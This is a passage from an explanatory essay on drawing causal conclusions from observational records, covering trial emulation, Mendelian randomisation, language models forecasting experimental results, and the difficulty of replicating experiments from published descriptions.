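The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the bottom row seems to show that it lowers the rate by 14 points. This is because most of the treated patients were severe cases, who recover less often whatever they take. The remedy is to calculate the recovery rate separately for each level of severity and average the results, weighting each by its share of all patients:

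P(recovery if everyone is treated) = Σ P(recovery | treated, severity s) × P(severity s).

This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 70 per cent with the drug and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent without it.

If nobody recorded how ill the patients were, only the bottom row is available. The same row would appear if doctors had given the drug at random and it was harmful. The record therefore fails the two-worlds test, as would records of ten million similar patients.

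Poor measurement is almost as bad. If the hospital recorded severity but put a random 20 per cent of patients in each group into the wrong category, the formula would give a recovery rate of about 61 per cent with the drug and 69 per cent without it. The drug would still look harmful after adjustment.

Adjusting for more variables isn't always better. If a drug works by reducing fever, adjusting for patients' temperature a week after treatment removes some of the drug's effect from the estimate. The analyst has to know which variables influenced the treatment and which resulted from it, and the data alone don't show this.

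### Why data alone rarely show what causes what

Suppose that in a survey 40 per cent of people sleep badly and are depressed, 40 per cent have neither problem, 10 per cent only sleep badly and 10 per cent are only depressed. If bad sleep causes depression, curing everyone's bad sleep would cut the rate of depression from 50 to 20 per cent. If depression causes bad sleep, curing it would leave the rate of depression at 50 per cent. Both explanations would produce the same survey results, as would a third in which chronic pain causes both problems.

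*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, gives a general version of this result. It builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: which things occur together ("seeing"), what would happen if somebody intervened ("doing"), and what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment ("imagining"). The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that answers to one kind of question almost never determine the answers to the next kind. Here "almost never" means that the exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences.

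An analyst who wants to know the effect of an intervention therefore has to add assumptions. The adjustment formula needs at least these:

- The records include every important confounder, measured accurately.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
- "Treated" means much the same thing for everyone.

Researchers can easily check the second condition by looking for groups in which everybody or nobody received the drug. Support for the first condition comes mainly from what doctors and biologists know about the disease and about how doctors choose treatments. No analysis of the records can prove that the first condition holds, but some can show that it doesn't. For example, researchers can look at an outcome that the drug should not affect. If patients on one heart drug also have less pneumonia than patients on another, they were probably healthier to begin with.

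Sometimes people know how the treatment was assigned. For example, if an insurer pays for a drug only from the age of 65, patients just under and just over that age should be alike in most other ways, so comparing them comes close to a randomised experiment. Some programs can also infer the direction of causation from data on three or more variables, but they too rely on assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

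The theorem is less discouraging for the record as a whole than for a single table of observations, because the record also contains the results of many past experiments. These results are evidence about "doing", and the assumptions usually come from them.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves menopausal symptoms, and by the 1990s many doctors believed it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined many observational studies and found that coronary heart disease was 34 per cent less common among women who took oestrogen with a progestin. The Women's Health Initiative trial randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo. In 2002 it reported 29 per cent more coronary disease in the hormone group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 63 per cent more.

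Confounding was the obvious explanation, since women who chose hormones were often richer and healthier than those who did not. But the observational studies also had a design flaw. *Point*, an article about such designs, explains that the studies started with women already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the early period of raised risk.

A study that leaves out the first years of treatment can make a harmful drug look protective. Suppose that 10,000 women not taking hormones have 20 heart attacks a year. Another 10,000 start taking them and have 35 attacks in the first year, 25 in the second and 15 in each of the next three, because many of the most vulnerable women have already had theirs. Over five years the hormone group has 105 attacks and the other group 100. If a study enrols current users at the start of the third year, it will record 45 attacks in the hormone group and 60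 in the other, and hormones will appear to prevent a quarter of heart attacks.

Target trial emulation avoids this mistake by analysing existing records as if they came from a specified randomised trial. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) sets out the general approach. The steps for hormone therapy are as follows.

1. Decide who could have joined the trial, such as women past the menopause who have no history of heart disease and have not taken hormones for two years.
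2. Define the treatments to compare, which here are starting oestrogen with a progestin and not starting it.
3. Replace random assignment by adjusting for everything recorded that affects both the decision to start and the risk of heart disease.
4. Begin counting on the day each woman is eligible and either starts or does not start, so that early heart attacks are included.
5. Choose the outcome and the length of follow-up.
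6. Choose the comparison. In an intention-to-treat analysis, a woman who starts hormones and gives up after a month still counts as a starter, as she would in a trial.
7. Repeat the procedure at later dates, since a woman who was eligible in one year may be eligible again two years later, and combine the results.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study in this way. It was one of the studies that had suggested hormone therapy protects against coronary disease. In the first two years, the disease was about 42 per cent more common among women who started the therapy than among those who did not, but the estimate was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 8 per cent less to 120 per cent more. Over the whole follow-up, the disease was about as common in both groups, so the apparent protection had disappeared.

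The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (2005) compared them with the women in the trial. After adjusting for confounding and for the time since each woman had started hormones, it found similar results in the two groups, except for some remaining difference in stroke.

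Both reanalyses came after the trial, so the researchers knew what answer to look for. The computer replications of Swanson's fish oil discovery had the same problem. But the design change had an independent justification, because no trial would leave out the first two years of treatment.

The trial also addressed a narrower question than many people assumed. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's results by time since the menopause. The risk of coronary disease on the combined treatment was 0.89 times the risk on placebo in women less than 10 years past the menopause, 1.22 times at 10 to 19 years and 1.71 times at 20 years or more. The trial's overall average does not accurately describe the many women who start hormones soon after the menopause.

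The design of an analysis can matter as much in other fields. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish study of when patients with kidney failure should start dialysis. Its emulation found almost no difference in deaths between early and late starters, in line with a randomised trial, but conventional analyses reversed the result. Such analyses often count patients as late starters only if they live long enough to start late, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

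### Thirty-two trials repeated with insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested emulation on a larger scale. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, describe the team's attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using three databases of US insurance claims. The team chose trials whose treatments and outcomes could be found in claims, and registered each protocol before seeing the results for each treatment group. It matched patients on more than 100 characteristics to imitate randomisation.

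| Measure of agreement | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The team defined close emulation after running the studies, so the figures in the middle column are probably somewhat inflated. The correlations are also fragile. Removing one or two possible outliers from the full set gave values between 0.44 and 0.86.

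A later analysis by Rachel Heyard and colleagues, which Wang, Tang and colleagues summarise, found that three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement:

- Some treatments began in hospital. Claims don't list drugs given there, so the emulation missed the first days of treatment, when much of the effect occurred, and included only patients who lived to go home.
- Some trials made patients give up their usual medicine when they joined. In a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, a three-drug inhaler reduced flare-ups by 15 per cent compared with a two-drug one, but part of the difference may have come from patients who were already taking three drugs and had to give one up. The emulation found 13 per cent more flare-ups with the three-drug inhaler.
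- Some drugs take a long time to work, and patients in ordinary practice often stop taking them sooner than patients in trials.

In all three cases the trial and the emulation partly addressed different questions. Confounding was also a problem. The SAVOR-TIMI trial found that saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, had no effect on heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths compared with placebo. Claims contain no placebo patients, so the team compared saxagliptin users with people starting a much cheaper, older diabetes drug. Before adjustment, saxagliptin seemed to reduce the risk by 35 per cent. Adjustment cut this to 19 per cent, removing about half of the false benefit. The remaining difference probably reflects saxagliptin users' wealth and other advantages, which claims record badly.

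Predicting a trial's result before the trial ends is a better test, because nobody can tune the analysis to a known result. The team did this for seven trials, six of which now have results, according to Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). In the table, 1 means no difference between the treatments.

| Trial | Condition | Predicted from claims | Trial result | Difference could be chance |
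|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.91 | 0.98 | Yes |
| GRADE | Diabetes | 1.01 | 0.79 | No |
| SEPRA | Diabetes | 1.30 | 1.16 | Yes |
| SOUL | Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.86 | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE | Prostate cancer | 1.35 | 1.28 | Yes |
| COBRRA-VTE | Blood clots | 0.67 | 0.44 | No |

SOUL is the most impressive of these, because the unadjusted figure was 0.54 and adjustment brought it almost exactly to the trial's result. PRONOUNCE is weak evidence because it stopped early with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it. In COBRRA-VTE, the claims data gave the right direction but understated the benefit.

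### The average and the individual study

Agreement is weaker across a wider set of emulations. Wang, Tang and colleagues collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, rising to 0.83 for the 62 close emulations. The emulations showed little bias on average, but almost all of them came after their trials had been published and only 35 per cent of the studies had a public protocol, so researchers may not have published emulations that disagreed with the trials.

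The latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers all kinds of observational studies, not only emulations. *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials* (2024) combined 34 earlier reviews, which included 2,869 trials and 3,924 observational studies. The average results of the trials and the observational studies differed by about 8 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1 to 15 per cent, and Cochrane had low confidence in this figure.

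An average like this can hide large errors that cancel out. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* also found little average difference between observational studies and trials across 29 reviews of drugs, but in 17.6 per cent of its comparisons the two differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Someone deciding about one drug needs to know how far a single study can be wrong.

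The RCT-DUPLICATE results suggest that 95 per cent of the differences between a trial and its emulation should fall between about 32 per cent lower and 48 per cent higher. Some of this spread is due to chance, including chance in the trials. But many useful heart and diabetes drugs reduce risk by only 15 or 20 per cent, and a single emulation can't reliably distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

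### Genes as a natural trial

Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants to avoid many confounders. Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is a matter of chance. If a variant raises the level of some substance in the blood, people with and without it are a little like the two arms of a trial that began at conception. Wealth, diet and smoking should not affect who carries the variant. The effect of the substance is then

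effect of substance on disease = effect of variant on disease / effect of variant on substance.

If a genetic variant lowers a kind of cholesterol by 0.5 units and the log odds of a heart attack by 0.25, then lowering that cholesterol by one unit would lower the log odds by 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, which cuts the odds by about 39 per cent.

The method requires that the variant changes the substance, that it isn't more common in groups whose health differs for other reasons, and that it affects the disease only through that substance. The last condition is the hardest to check, because many genes have several effects.

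The best-known success involves PCSK9, a gene that affects LDL cholesterol. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that white participants in a long-running American health study who had one variant of the gene had 15 per cent less LDL cholesterol and 47 per cent less coronary disease than those without it. Drug companies developed medicines that block the PCSK9 protein, and in 2017 a trial with 27,564 patients showed that one of them, evolocumab, reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events.

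The genetic evidence correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Evolocumab lowered LDL cholesterol by 59 per cent, about four times as much as the variant did, yet reduced the trial's main set of events by only 15 per cent. Carriers have low cholesterol for their whole lives, while the patients took the drug for about two years, often after decades of damage to their arteries.

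Inferring cause from genetic records clearly failed for homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. People with two copies of a common variant of the gene MTHFR have higher homocysteine. In 2002, researchers who combined the published studies found that these people also had more heart disease, and inferred that homocysteine was a cause. Vitamin B supplements lower homocysteine by about a quarter, but trials with more than 37,000 people found that the supplements did not prevent heart attacks.

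In 2012 Robert Clarke and colleagues explained much of the discrepancy. They gathered large data sets whose results on the variant and heart disease had not been published, and found almost no association. The odds ratio was 1.02, compared with 1.15 in the published studies. Journals had apparently received or accepted mainly the positive results. The logic of the method was sound, but a person or program relying on the published papers would have reached the wrong conclusion.

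### Can a language model run the analysis?

Emulating a trial takes a lot of tedious work, such as finding out which of a hospital's tables lists the drugs patients actually received, rather than those doctors ordered, and deciding which date should count as the start of treatment. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Mayo Clinic in which a language model does this work from a protocol that people have written.

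The test covered 24 protocols, each run twice in each of three difficult artificial databases, for 144 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the program ran and all five outputs, including the final list of eligible patients, matched the reference answer. The model received written procedures for using the database, chosen to suit each stage of the work, and one clarification of the protocol. It succeeded in 137 attempts, or 95.1 per cent. A version that searched the same procedures by keyword succeeded in 60.4 per cent, and one that received only the database's structure never succeeded.

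The failures were often hard to notice. Li and colleagues also adapted two earlier systems and ran them on a database with 1,024 tables. One of these produced a program that ran in 41 of 48 attempts, but only one attempt got everything right. In 23 of those 41, the program returned an empty list of patients. Feedback didn't always help the Mayo system either. Across all four databases in the test, including an easy one, the clarification corrected 19 wrong answers but made 11 right ones wrong.

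Li and colleagues tested whether the system selects the patients that the protocol describes, and it seems to do so in a well-documented database. They did not test whether the resulting estimate of a drug's effect is correct. That depends on the protocol and on whether the hospital recorded the confounders, such as severity scores, because the system can't fill in values that were never recorded.

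Automation could also do harm. If an emulation takes an hour instead of six months, a careless team can run hundreds and publish only the ones that look interesting, as has already happened with simple associations from NHANES. Registering each protocol before looking at the outcomes, as the RCT-DUPLICATE team did, would limit this.

### When can records replace a trial?

Records are most useful when a trial has already answered a similar question. The RCT-DUPLICATE team proposes to emulate the completed trial from records first, measure the emulation's error, and then use the same data and methods for the new question. In a simplified example, a trial of a drug after hip replacement gives a ratio of 0.80 and the emulation gives 0.88, which is too high by a factor of 1.10. If the same method gives 0.77 for knee replacement, the corrected figure is 0.77 / 1.10 = 0.70. The correction assumes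 that the error is the same for knees as for hips, which nobody can test without the second trial. That assumption is reasonable for two similar operations but much riskier for a different disease.

Without such a trial to check against, records are best at comparing two drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients for the same illness. The outcome should be well recorded, as hospital admissions are, and the difference should be large. Records are weakest at comparing treatment with no treatment when the decision to treat depends on a patient's wealth, frailty or interest in healthy living, as it often does with vitamins, diets and expensive new drugs.

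Records are better suited to studying unexpected side effects than benefits, because a doctor who doesn't know about a side effect can't take it into account when choosing a drug. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, found no difference on average between the risks of harm estimated from trials and from observational studies. Records may also be the only practical source of evidence on rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 20,000 users, a trial that gives it to 5,000 people will probably include no cases, while a database of two million users should contain about 100.

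No analysis of records can show the effect of a treatment that nobody in them has taken. This rules out new drugs and many of the links that literature-based discovery proposes. Insurance claims, for instance, would not have shown which people with Raynaud's disease bought fish oil capsules. An emulation is possible when the proposed drug is already widely used for something else, as indomethacin was when Swanson and Smalheiser connected it with Alzheimer's disease.

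## Can the result of an experiment be predicted from earlier papers?

Language models can predict the results of some experiments better than chance, and in a few tests better than experts. When a forecaster has seen only earlier work, the accuracy of the predictions directly measures how much of the information in new results was already in the record. Before the 2017 trial of evolocumab, for example, a reader who knew the genetic studies of PCSK9 could have predicted that the drug would prevent heart attacks, though not by how much.

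These forecasts are based on text, unlike those from a physical simulation or a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The forecaster predicts what an experiment found, not only which concepts researchers would connect next, as in time-sliced tests of mined links.

### How much of the answer a forecast supplies

Accuracy makes a forecast look more complete than it is. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has 1 bit of it. An experiment that settles the question supplies the whole bit. If a forecaster is right with probability p, the uncertainty that remains after the forecast is

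H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An experiment with two equally likely outcomes provides one bit of information. If a forecaster predicts either outcome with accuracy p, the information left for the experiment to provide is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At 80 per cent accuracy this is about 0.72 bits, so the forecast provides about 0.28. A forecaster needs about 89 per cent accuracy to provide half a bit.

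The figure of 0.28 applies when the forecaster is equally sure of every answer. Suppose instead that it is right 95 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 65 per cent on the other half, and that it reports which half each question is in. Its accuracy is still 80 per cent, but it supplies 0.39 bits per question on average, because users know which answers are more reliable.

The two answers must also be equally likely. If 80 per cent of the experiments in a field give a positive result, a forecaster who always predicts "positive" is right 80 per cent of the time but gives no information beyond the base rate.

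If a forecaster using only earlier papers predicts a result accurately, those papers contained at least enough information to make that forecast. A poor forecast doesn't prove that the information was missing, since a better reader might have predicted the result.

### Choosing between two abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test based on abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that changed the result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", but kept the background and methods the same. The forecaster has to pick the real version.

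Luo and colleagues counted the version with the lower perplexity as a language model's choice. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each word in turn. The last column below shows H(p) calculated from each accuracy figure.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Bits supplied per question |
|---|---|---|
| 171 neuroscientists | 63.4% | 0.05 |
| The fifth of answers from those with most expertise on the question | 66.2% | 0.08 |
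| Average language model | 81.4% | 0.31 |
| BrainGPT, trained further on neuroscience papers | 86% | 0.42 |

The BrainGPT figure comes from Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Measured in bits, the average model's predictions gave about six times as much information about the answer as the neuroscientists' did, but still less than a third of what was needed to be certain of it. The true figures are somewhat higher for both, because people and models were more often right when they were more confident.

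The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods, as one would expect if a study's design and the earlier literature limit what it is likely to find. But scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and may choose background that leads up to it. Someone planning an experiment has no finished abstract, and no two candidate results, one of which is certain to be right. BrainBench therefore probably overstates how well the same models would forecast an experiment that nobody has run.

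*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests the models rely on general statistical patterns and don't need to follow an argument as a human reader would. This doesn't make their forecasts less accurate, but the forecasts come without an explanation, which scientists usually want as much as the result.

The original test used models from 2023 or earlier. Current models might do better, although in that test, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

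### Survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show different messages to different groups of people and compare their answers to the same questions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 such experiments, all preregistered and run on nationally representative samples of Americans. They described fictional participants to GPT-4 by characteristics such as age, education and political party, gave it the messages and questions, and had it predict each person's answers. They used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results.

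The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people, and prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the model's forecasts with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

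A correlation of 0.85 means that the forecasts account for about 72 per cent of the variation among the effects (0.85²), but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this error, predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones, and according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, human forecasters overestimated them too. The forecasts are therefore much better for choosing which of several messages to test than for deciding how many participants a study needs.

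Training language models on past experiments can improve their forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which also improved predictions for studies the models had not seen.

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many ways of changing people's attitudes or behaviour. Across the 606 effects in these studies, its correlations were still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason for the lower correlations is that researchers only include an idea in a megastudy if they expect it to work, so the real differences between the ideas are small and hard to predict.

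Much of the information behind these forecasts probably didn't come from scientific papers. GPT-4 learned from a lot of ordinary writing, including Americans' arguments about taxes and vaccines. Their reactions to a political message can partly be inferred from that writing. This suggests the forecasts should be worse where such writing is scarce, and Bickley expects the largest gaps for new issues and for groups that write little online. The *Nature* study found some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

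Some researchers want to go further and replace human participants with simulated ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) finds little agreement on what evidence would justify this. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls the practice unreliable and mainly studies an alternative, in which researchers still recruit people and use the model's predictions as extra information. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich, told the Science Media Center that he feared a degenerative process in which synthetic results are used to generate more synthetic data. A forecast made from earlier papers contains no new observations, so if somebody publishes it as a finding, later readers will count the old evidence twice.

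### Had the model already seen the result?

If a model read an experiment's result in training and is only recalling it, its forecast is not evidence that the result could have been predicted from earlier papers. Researchers call this problem leakage. *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* set an early standard that the training data should include no earlier data from the experiment, but acknowledged that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on a huge collection of text.

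In one of several checks on BrainBench, Luo and colleagues compared each passage's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. The Gettysburg Address is hard to compress but very easy for a model to predict, because the model has seen it many times. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, but neither did scientific articles known to be in some models' training data, so the check can't detect a paper that a model has read only once.

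Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although preprints of the early ones had more time to reach the training data. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

For the survey experiments, the main safeguard against GPT-4 having already seen the results was the studies' dates. Many of the studies appeared after its training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for the ones that nobody had published or posted online by then.

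The safest method is to make the forecast before the data exist. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted how 600 people would answer personality questions months before they answered. The results therefore couldn't have leaked into its training data, but average answers to a questionnaire are easier to predict than the effect of a new treatment.

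### Predicting the next paper

Two benchmarks from 2026 set a broader task, in which a model receives some of the papers that a later paper built on and must work out what the later paper contributed.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can predict a paper's main idea from summaries of the two "parent" papers it combined. The test uses about 17,000 examples from eight fields, and another model scores each prediction from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea. Gemini 3 Pro did no better than Qwen3-4B, a small open model that averaged 4.75. That score usually means the prediction has the right topic but misses the main contribution. After He-Yueya and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to produce ideas closer to the real ones, it scored about 34 per cent higher than Gemini 3 Pro on papers with unfamiliar parents. It improved in all eight fields, although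 this training covered only papers on language technology.

This training used papers from before July 2023, and the test used later ones. The split doesn't rule out leakage, because the underlying models had already been trained on general text collected after that date, which may have included some of the test papers.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled dates more strictly in *PreScience*. They took AI papers published between October 2024 and September 2025, gave models the titles and abstracts of each paper's most influential references, and had the models write the paper's title and abstract.

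| Text compared with the real abstract | Similarity, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Random paper in the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the references, chosen at random | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.60 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with tools to search earlier papers | 5.86 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Copying out one of the references would score 4.31, so GPT-5's score was only about a quarter of the way from there to a perfect one. GPT-5 also did the scoring, though Ajith and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models similarly. Leakage seems to have made little difference, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored no higher than GPT-5 even though their training data, unlike GPT-5's, ran past the start of the test period. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which solved some of the Erdős problems, so the scores may already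 be out of date.

Some individual predictions were very close. A September 2025 paper showed that a language model's internal activity contains a direction that indicates whether the model can answer a question from the text provided. The GPT-5 system with search tools proposed "answerability directions" and a similar experiment, and scored 9. Its training data ended in September 2024, and its tools could find only work published before the paper it was predicting.

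Both benchmarks also give the model a large hint, because picking the references required knowing the finished paper. A million earlier papers form about 500 billion pairs, so naming one pair can supply up to log₂(500 billion) ≈ 39 bits of information. The model can then skip much of the work of discovery, as could the programs that reconstructed Swanson's fish oil argument from the articles he had cited.

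These scores also don't measure how well models predict results. A model can correctly predict that somebody will combine two methods without predicting whether the combination will work. The benchmarks can hardly distinguish these two abilities, because researchers seldom publish combinations that failed.

### Why published results are easier to predict

The same bias affects any test that uses published papers. A forecaster who knew nothing about the drugs and predicted success for every one of Turner's antidepressant trials would have been right 51 per cent of the time by the regulator's judgement (38 of 74), but 94 per cent of the time by the versions published in journals (48 of 51).

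BrainBench avoids the simplest form of this problem by giving the model two versions of every abstract, but the model can still choose the one that sounds more like a publishable finding. The survey experiments are probably less affected, because their designers registered them in advance and some were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

The results that forecasters fail to predict provide the most information. A result that a forecaster gave probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits when it happens. Suppose a forecaster predicts the results of 100 experiments, gives each prediction a 95 per cent chance of being right, and is right about 95 of them. The 95 results it predicted correctly provide 0.07 bits each, or about 7 bits in total, and the five it got wrong provide 4.3 bits each, or about 22 bits in total. Those five results therefore provide about three-quarters of the new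 information.

On BrainBench, how hard a question was for people correlated only weakly with how hard it was for models (0.15), while the same questions tended to be hard for different models (0.75). Models might therefore predict some findings that experts would not, but comparing several models' answers is unlikely to reveal the errors they share.

Models also seem to drift towards familiar ideas. Ajith and colleagues had GPT-5 write a year of imaginary AI papers, adding each day's papers to the literature that the next day's could build on. The papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period, and they became less novel over time, mainly because they increasingly resembled earlier imaginary papers.

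Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon a study when a model predicts a different result from the one they expect. Sometimes the model will be right and the study would be a waste of money. But the model may be repeating an error in the literature, in which case the study could lead to a breakthrough. Anyone forecasting the Women's Health Initiative trial from the papers available in 2001 would probably have predicted confidently, but wrongly, that hormone therapy prevents heart disease.

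## Can an experiment be repeated from its published description?

Often an experiment can't be repeated from its published description without help from the people who ran it. When a large project set out to repeat 193 cancer experiments, its staff could not write a complete protocol for any of them from the published paper alone. This limits what anyone can extract from the literature, because a program that mines papers, or a model that forecasts results from them, has only the descriptions, which may leave out details the experiments depended on.

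### The laser that nobody built from a paper

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. It was fairly cheap and fitted easily into a laboratory. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

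Secrecy was part of the reason. Some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. But even open laboratories couldn't pass on everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory shared equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. One team found this machining impossible, while an American team succeeded completely with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

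Tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist Michael Polanyi, is skill or detail that practitioners have but do not write down. Some of it is hard to put into words, and some would be easy to write down if anyone realised it mattered. It can take a long time to spread. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses. Western scientists first managed to repeat them in 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

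The laser study covers about a dozen laboratories in a field that was then new, and Collins acknowledged that such a field suited his argument unusually well. He didn't claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. By the time he wrote, one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the measurements were correct.

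### What 193 cancer experiments were missing

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat important experiments from 53 widely cited papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports how far each experiment got.

| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Chosen for replication | 193 |
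| Paper contained enough detail for a complete protocol | 0 |
| Original authors were very or extremely helpful | 79 |
| Reviewers approved the new protocol | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Even the best descriptions lacked details such as catalogue numbers or how densely the cells were growing when the researchers treated them. The worst did not give the number of cells injected into each mouse or the days of measurement. For 61 experiments, the original authors didn't reply or gave no help. Others were generous, and one group sent the missing details and an additional test it had left out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

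Even with complete protocols, about two-thirds of the experiments that started needed changes, although reviewers had approved the protocols and the journal had invited the original authors to take part in the review. In one experiment, the procedure was meant to give mice tumours but none grew, so the team had to change the source of the cells and the way it prepared them.

The team stopped some of the 143 unfinished experiments because of cost or delay, so not all of them are unrepeatable. One group agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement to transfer it was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team had to remake the DNA itself. The figures measure how hard it is to repeat published work on a limited budget.

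Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, found that the median positive effect was 85 per cent smaller in the completed replications than in the original experiments. Of the 97 positive effects that they could test for statistical significance, 42 (43 per cent) were significant in the original direction in the replications. If the original results had been accurate, about 87 per cent should have been.

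Some shrinkage is normal even when an effect is real. Small experiments give noisy estimates, and if journals publish mainly the significant ones, the published estimates will tend to be too high. The original positive effects came from experiments with a median sample size of 8, compared with 12 in the replications. But this bias can't easily explain why so many effects almost disappeared.

### Brazil and the social sciences

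The cancer project chose prominent papers, which may not be typical. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead took random experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers that used one of three common methods. It kept only cheap experiments that needed no special materials, and aimed to have three laboratories repeat each one. Fifty-six laboratories contributed data. A committee that hadn't seen the results excluded 53 of the 143 replications, mostly for departing from the protocol or for faults in the design, which left 45 experiments.

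Between 20 and 44 per cent of these experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The median difference between the treated and untreated groups was 80 per cent in the original papers and 8 per cent in the replications. Some of the replications had too little statistical power, but the success rate was still only 26 to 38 per cent in experiments with enough power.

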